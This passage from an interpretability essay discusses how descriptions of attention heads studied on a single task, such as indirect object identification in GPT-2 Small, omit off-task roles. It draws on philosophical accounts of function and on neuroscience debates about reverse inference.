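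Better gradients don't solve this problem. Both refined methods that Li and Subramani used still multiply the gradient, or a signal that replaces it, by the difference in activation between the two prompts. Researchers also try to make those prompts as similar as possible so that the score isolates the task, but the more similar they are, the more of the component's other work cancels out.

The logit difference also excludes some of a head's effects. If a head raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" by one each, it may take a lot of probability away from "the" or "them", but the logit difference stays the same. The measure also covers only the prediction at the end of the prompt. The same head runs at every earlier position, where it might help to predict "store" after "went to the", but the logit difference doesn't include its effect on those earlier predictions.

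Finally, the cut-off removes components whose effects are too weak or too inconsistent across prompts. Li and Subramani's main analysis kept only components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts, so it would drop a head that was decisive on only 40% of them. When they required a component to appear on every prompt, the task's EAP-IG circuit contained, on average, only 38.5% of the heads and blocks in a single prompt's circuit. A cut-off can also hide a head's second role, as it did for the five IOI heads in GPT-2 XL that fell outside the top ten for Colored Objects.

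### An invented head

Imagine a head that helps with a task which comes up once in every 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. On those tokens it reduces the loss by 2 nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. This makes the model's probability for the right token about 7.4 times higher. The head also does something else on 3 tokens in every 100, where it saves 0.4 nats, and it has no effect on the remaining text. Over a million tokens, this adds up as follows:

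| Text | Tokens | Saving per token | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 100 | 2 nats | 200 nats |
| Other text | 30,000 | 0.4 nats | 12,000 nats |

About 98% of the head's contribution (12,000 of 12,200 nats) is off-task. A researcher who studied only the task would see a large, reliable effect and have no reason to suspect that the head does anything else.

A random sample of ordinary text would reveal more of the head's other work than a search for the tokens on which the head saves the most. Among 1,000 random tokens, about 30 would show the other work and most likely none would show the task. The 50 tokens with the largest savings out of the million would all come from the task, because 2 is more than 0.4.

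The 98% also depends on the text. In a specialised collection where the task comes up on one token in 100, the off-task share would be 0.012 / 0.032, or about 38%. On the task prompts it would be zero. The head's weights are the same in all three cases, so "most of what this head does" is meaningful only for a specified text. The average loss is also not always what matters. If the rare task is writing malicious code, a safety researcher may care much more about the 2% than the 98%.

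### A rule that held on written sentences

The description of the Claude 3.5 Haiku head that attends to the odd one out among places is well tested, but it covers only part of what the head does. Luger and colleagues call the head's rule same-set suppression. They got the idea from a text about basketball, in which the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In sentences they then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

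In 98% of Luger and colleagues' 185 test sentences about cities, the head attended most to the foreign city, compared with the 20% expected from choosing among the five at random. The head's QK circuit explains this preference. The researchers computed the head's query vector for each country, which determines what a token attends to, and its key vector for each city, which determines what attends to it. After they subtracted the averages, the cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities is positive, at 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

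The head therefore seems to lower a country's attention to its own cities without doing anything special for foreign ones. In a sentence with four of the country's own cities and one foreign city, this looks like a search for the odd one out. Most texts have no such contrast, so the rule would predict only which places the head doesn't attend to, and something else would have to determine where it does attend.

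The rule can be hard to recognise in ordinary text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, for example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features into the stream at that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts.

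With the other 51 African countries, however, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08. Most of the drop from 0.87 therefore also occurs when one foreign country replaces another, which the rule doesn't explain. The roles are also reversed from those in the written sentences, since here the country that doesn't belong does the attending. Luger and colleagues were not surprised by this, because they regard their sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour.

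The 98% is good evidence that the rule is real. But the 185 sentences all had the same wording, and many of the dataset examples didn't fit the rule or were hard to classify, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much of the head's ordinary behavior follows the rule.

### Four kinds of omission

What a task-restricted description leaves out can be of four kinds, and they cause different problems.

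| What is missing | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other jobs | The line width head also links the two halves of a year | The account of line breaks is still true, but not the claim that the head does nothing else |
| The general rule | L10H7 lowers the logit of any copied token, not only of names | The description is true of the task prompts but gives no reason to expect the head to act elsewhere |
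| The conditions that switch a role on | Head 1.4 in the docstring model changes its attention pattern if an equals sign comes just before the comma | Predictions can fail on new prompts from the same task |
| What else depends on the component | The docstring model needs head 1.4 to predict indentation | Predictions about the effects of removing the head are wrong |

Leaving out a condition is the only omission likely to make a description wrong on its own task. For example, a researcher who had seen head 1.4 only on function arguments without default values could describe it perfectly on those prompts but be wrong about "size=None, files", which is part of the same task.

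We can't always tell which kind of omission a description contains. When the same-set suppression head attends between things that aren't places, it could be doing a separate job or following a rule that nobody has yet stated in general terms.

### Functions relative to a chosen capacity

Whether the other three omissions are errors depends on what it means to give a component a role. Philosophers had worked on this question long before anyone applied it to language models. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a part has a function only relative to an explanation of something that the whole system can do. In a slightly simplified form, the definition is:

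A component's function in a system is relative to an account of how the system is able to do something. Its function is to do F if it can do F in the system and the account adequately explains the system's ability partly by appealing to this fact.

The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Calling it a pump sounds right and calling it a noise-maker sounds odd because people are usually thinking about how oxygen and food are transported. The noise could be the function if they were explaining some other capacity. Cummins also describes an assembly line that makes several products. A worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product and still be that worker's function in making another.

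By this definition, a description of what a component does on one task can be both true and complete. In an account of how GPT-2 Small completes IOI prompts, the function of head 9.9 is to copy the name. Whatever the head does on recipes is part of explaining a different capacity, so leaving it out is not an error, just as an account of circulation can leave out the noise the heart makes.

The definition also gives a useful verdict on L10H7. On IOI prompts the head lowers the logit of the right name, so an account of how the model gets the name right can't appeal to it. "Negative name mover" is therefore the name of an effect, like the heart's noise, and not of a function in that task. Relative to the capacity to predict ordinary text, the head does have a function, which is to suppress copies. (If one instead asks how the model avoids being overconfident about names, it might have a function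 on IOI as well. The verdict changes with the capacity, as Cummins would expect.)

A part can have a function without being necessary. In Cummins's example, the left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, although a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. The same reasoning applies to self-repair in GPT-2 Small, which does almost as well on IOI without its three name movers. Copying the name could still have been their function.

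The definition doesn't justify every description tied to one task. Cummins thought an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity they explain, and very different from it in kind. The description "copies the name it attends to" meets this standard because copying is much simpler than working out who received the drink. The description "is the IOI head" doesn't, because it explains the model's ability to do IOI by citing a part that does IOI.

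Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, added a distinction that helps to decide which descriptions will hold outside the task. Describing the heart as distributing oxygen, circulating blood or expelling blood is contextual, because it mentions things outside the heart. Describing it as contracting is isolated, because the heart does that by itself. Similarly, one can know that a spark plug makes sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine. A constitutive description covers what is inside the part, such as the heart's muscle.

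For a name mover such as head 9.9, "supplies the indirect object" is a contextual description, because it depends on the inhibition heads steering 9.9's attention away from the wrong name. "Copies what it attends to" is closer to an isolated description, and a description of the head's W_QK and W_OV matrices would be constitutive. If Craver's distinction is useful here, the isolated description should hold on other tasks more often than the contextual one. The evidence so far is consistent with this, since most of the name movers also help on repeated random tokens, and those in GPT-2 Medium also copy colours.

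This suggests that researchers should state a component's isolated activity separately from its role, even when studying a single task. But the test is easier for name movers than for most heads, because copying is simple. For the line width head, no single known description of its isolated activity covers all three behaviours.

Craver holds that functions depend on perspective but that the hierarchy of mechanisms inside mechanisms does not. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* objects that if functions are relative to a perspective, the levels of the hierarchy must be too. In a transformer, this objection affects circuits more than heads. The architecture fixes the boundaries between heads, whatever the researcher is interested in. But a head belongs to "the IOI circuit" only relative to a task, a measure and a cut-off, so it would be a mistake to treat the circuit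 as a part of the model that exists independently of those choices.

### Stability and specificity

A component can have a function in Cummins's sense even if the causal relation behind it is fragile. Other philosophers of science, especially James Woodward, have therefore asked how causal relations differ. Two of the properties they discuss matter for off-task roles.

A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. For an attention head, those conditions include the prompt's wording and subject, and everything the other components are doing.

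A cause can be specific in two senses. In the first, it has only one effect, or very few. One can test a circuit for this by ablating it and comparing the harm across tasks, as Deng and colleagues did with groups of features. Li and Subramani's specificity gap instead compares the harm that ablating different circuits does to the same task. In the second sense, a cause is specific if many different changes to it produce many correspondingly different changes in the effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense, unlike its on/off switch.

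Name movers raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, but they also copy tokens that aren't names. A researcher could therefore use head 9.9, a name mover, to control which name the model favours on IOI prompts and still be wrong to assume that changing the head affects nothing else. By contrast, ablating all the MLP blocks after the first stops GPT-2 Small from doing IOI but explains little about how the model selects the name, much as unplugging a radio explains little about how it selects a station.

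*Measuring causal specificity*, by Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, proposed a measure based on information theory and showed that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. For example, if a head copies whichever name it attends to without error, and a researcher makes it attend to each of 64 names equally often, then knowing which name it attended to gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about which logit rises. If the prompts contain only two names, and the head attends to each equally often, the figure is 1 bit. Like the invented head's 98%, this number depends on the set of texts as well as the head.

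Stability also comes in degrees, so asking which changes a relation holds under is more useful than calling it stable or unstable. IOI prompts vary the names, places and objects within 15 templates. The 185 sentences vary the countries and cities but not the wording. The rule for L10H7 has passed a much broader test, on ordinary web text, although it doesn't explain everything the head does there.

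I don't think this has to conflict with Cummins's account, under which a role can be true even if it depends on one kind of prompt, but it does impose a condition.

An account of how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects has to hold for the sentences in which the model identifies them, not only for 15 templates. If a small change in wording breaks the account, it explains something narrower than indirect object identification. If a component's role changes on text outside the task, that does not count against the account. The change does matter when someone uses the role found on the task to predict what the component does on other text, or to choose which components to remove.

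### The same dispute about brain regions

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about a similar problem. A brain region that seems specialised for one task is often active in many others.

Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* examines what he called reverse inference, which is concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is taking place. In a database of brain scans, Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). Activity in the area therefore multiplies the odds that language is involved by about 2.3, a ratio known as the Bayes factor, which would raise a 50% initial probability to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

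The invented head helps on every task token and on about 3% of other tokens, so the same calculation gives a Bayes factor of about 33, which counts as strong evidence that the model is doing the task. But the task is rare. In every million tokens, the head helps on 30,100, and only 100 of those belong to the task. Someone who saw the head at work and concluded that the model was doing the task would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

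Succession accounts for less than half of the reduction in loss that L12H0, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B, provides on ordinary text. The head's contribution to a prediction is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is counting.

Poldrack also found that smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were likewise more specific than their circuits of heads and blocks. The drawback of using smaller units was that few of those neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

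One response is to look for a more general function. For example, a brain region that others had called the visual word form area is also active when people name pictures or read braille. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested that its function is to integrate sensory and motor information, which would cover all these cases. Klein discusses their proposal in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*.

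Klein gives one example in favour of this strategy and one against it. A computer's subroutine for Fourier transforms may compress images in one program and separate audio channels in another, but it always performs the same mathematical operation, and identifying that operation is informative. The example against is the pistons in some trucks, which drive the wheels most of the time but slow them when the engine brake is on. A description covering both roles would be that the pistons help to control the truck's speed, but this is true of nearly everything under the bonnet.

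L10H7 resembles the subroutine, because "lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to copy" covers what it does with names, random tokens and ordinary words, yet excludes most of what a head could do. The line width head resembles the piston. "Attends to an earlier token related to the current one" covers what it does with line breaks, years and split words, but also describes many other heads. Price and Friston's strategy therefore works for some heads and not others, and finding out which requires looking for the general rule and testing it.

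Klein instead ties functions to contexts. If a region does F in context C, and a new case falls within C, one can infer that the region does F there too. But it is hard to know what counts as the same context. Klein argues that a context is, strictly, the network of regions working together, and that an experimental task is only a stand-in for that network.

IOI and Colored Objects look alike to a person because both require copying the right item from the prompt, and GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same heads for both. But the inhibition heads, which point to the wrong name in IOI, spread their attention over all the colours in Colored Objects. Someone who treated the two tasks as one context would have predicted these heads' role incorrectly. Grouping a component's activity by the components that drive it and use its output, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons, comes closer to what Klein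 recommends.

A context-dependent description is a list that can always be extended, and critics object that such a list doesn't predict anything. Its defenders reply that it gives researchers a starting assumption for each new context, which is that the region does one of the things already on the list. For the line width head, researchers would first check whether its behaviour on, say, long product codes is another case of joining split words. If it isn't, they would add a new entry to the list. This prediction is weaker than one from a general rule, but it can still turn out to be wrong.

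In *Neural reuse*, Anderson takes a position between the two. In a review of 1,469 brain-scanning experiments, a typical region was active in nine of eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. Anderson proposes that each region has a fixed low-level "working", which the brain puts to many "uses" by combining the region with different others. The mover heads fit this well, with copying as the working and names and colours as two of the uses. L12H0 fits less well, because turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and turning "Test" into the last letter of an acronym don't appear to be the same working. A single head can apparently have more than one.

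The comparison with the brain has limits. Every head runs on every token, so finding that a head is active in nine domains would mean little. The head matters in a domain only if its output changes the prediction, which researchers can test by ablating it on any text. Researchers who rely on brain scans usually can't run a test like this. A researcher who infers a head's general role from one task is therefore accepting uncertainty that further experiments could reduce.

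### What a task study supports

Head 9.9 is a good test of which claims follow from a task study, because its role on IOI has unusually detailed support.

| Claim | Supported by the IOI study? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 contributes to the right name on these prompts | Yes | Nothing, provided the study states its prompts, replacement values and measure |
| 9.9 copies the names it attends to on these prompts | Yes | Nothing |
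| 9.9 copies whatever it attends to | Only in part | Checks on other kinds of token and on ordinary text |
| 9.9 is the IOI head | No | A survey of its effects on broad text, and evidence that the task relies on it |
| Removing 9.9 removes only IOI | No | Ablations on broad text, with results for the worst-affected tokens |
| A head outside the circuit plays no part in IOI | No | Ablations that also test for backup heads and for work done equally on both prompts |

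Calling a head "the IOI head" can mean that the task depends on the head or that the task is mainly what the head does, and these claims need different evidence. Ablating the head on IOI prompts can test the first claim. Here the result counts against it, since the model's performance barely drops even when all three name movers are ablated. No experiment confined to IOI prompts can establish the second claim.

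"Removing it removes only IOI" is the riskiest of these claims, because people may act on it. It is true only if the head has no other important function and no other behaviour depends on its output. A completely accurate description of the head's role on the task could still provide no evidence about either condition.
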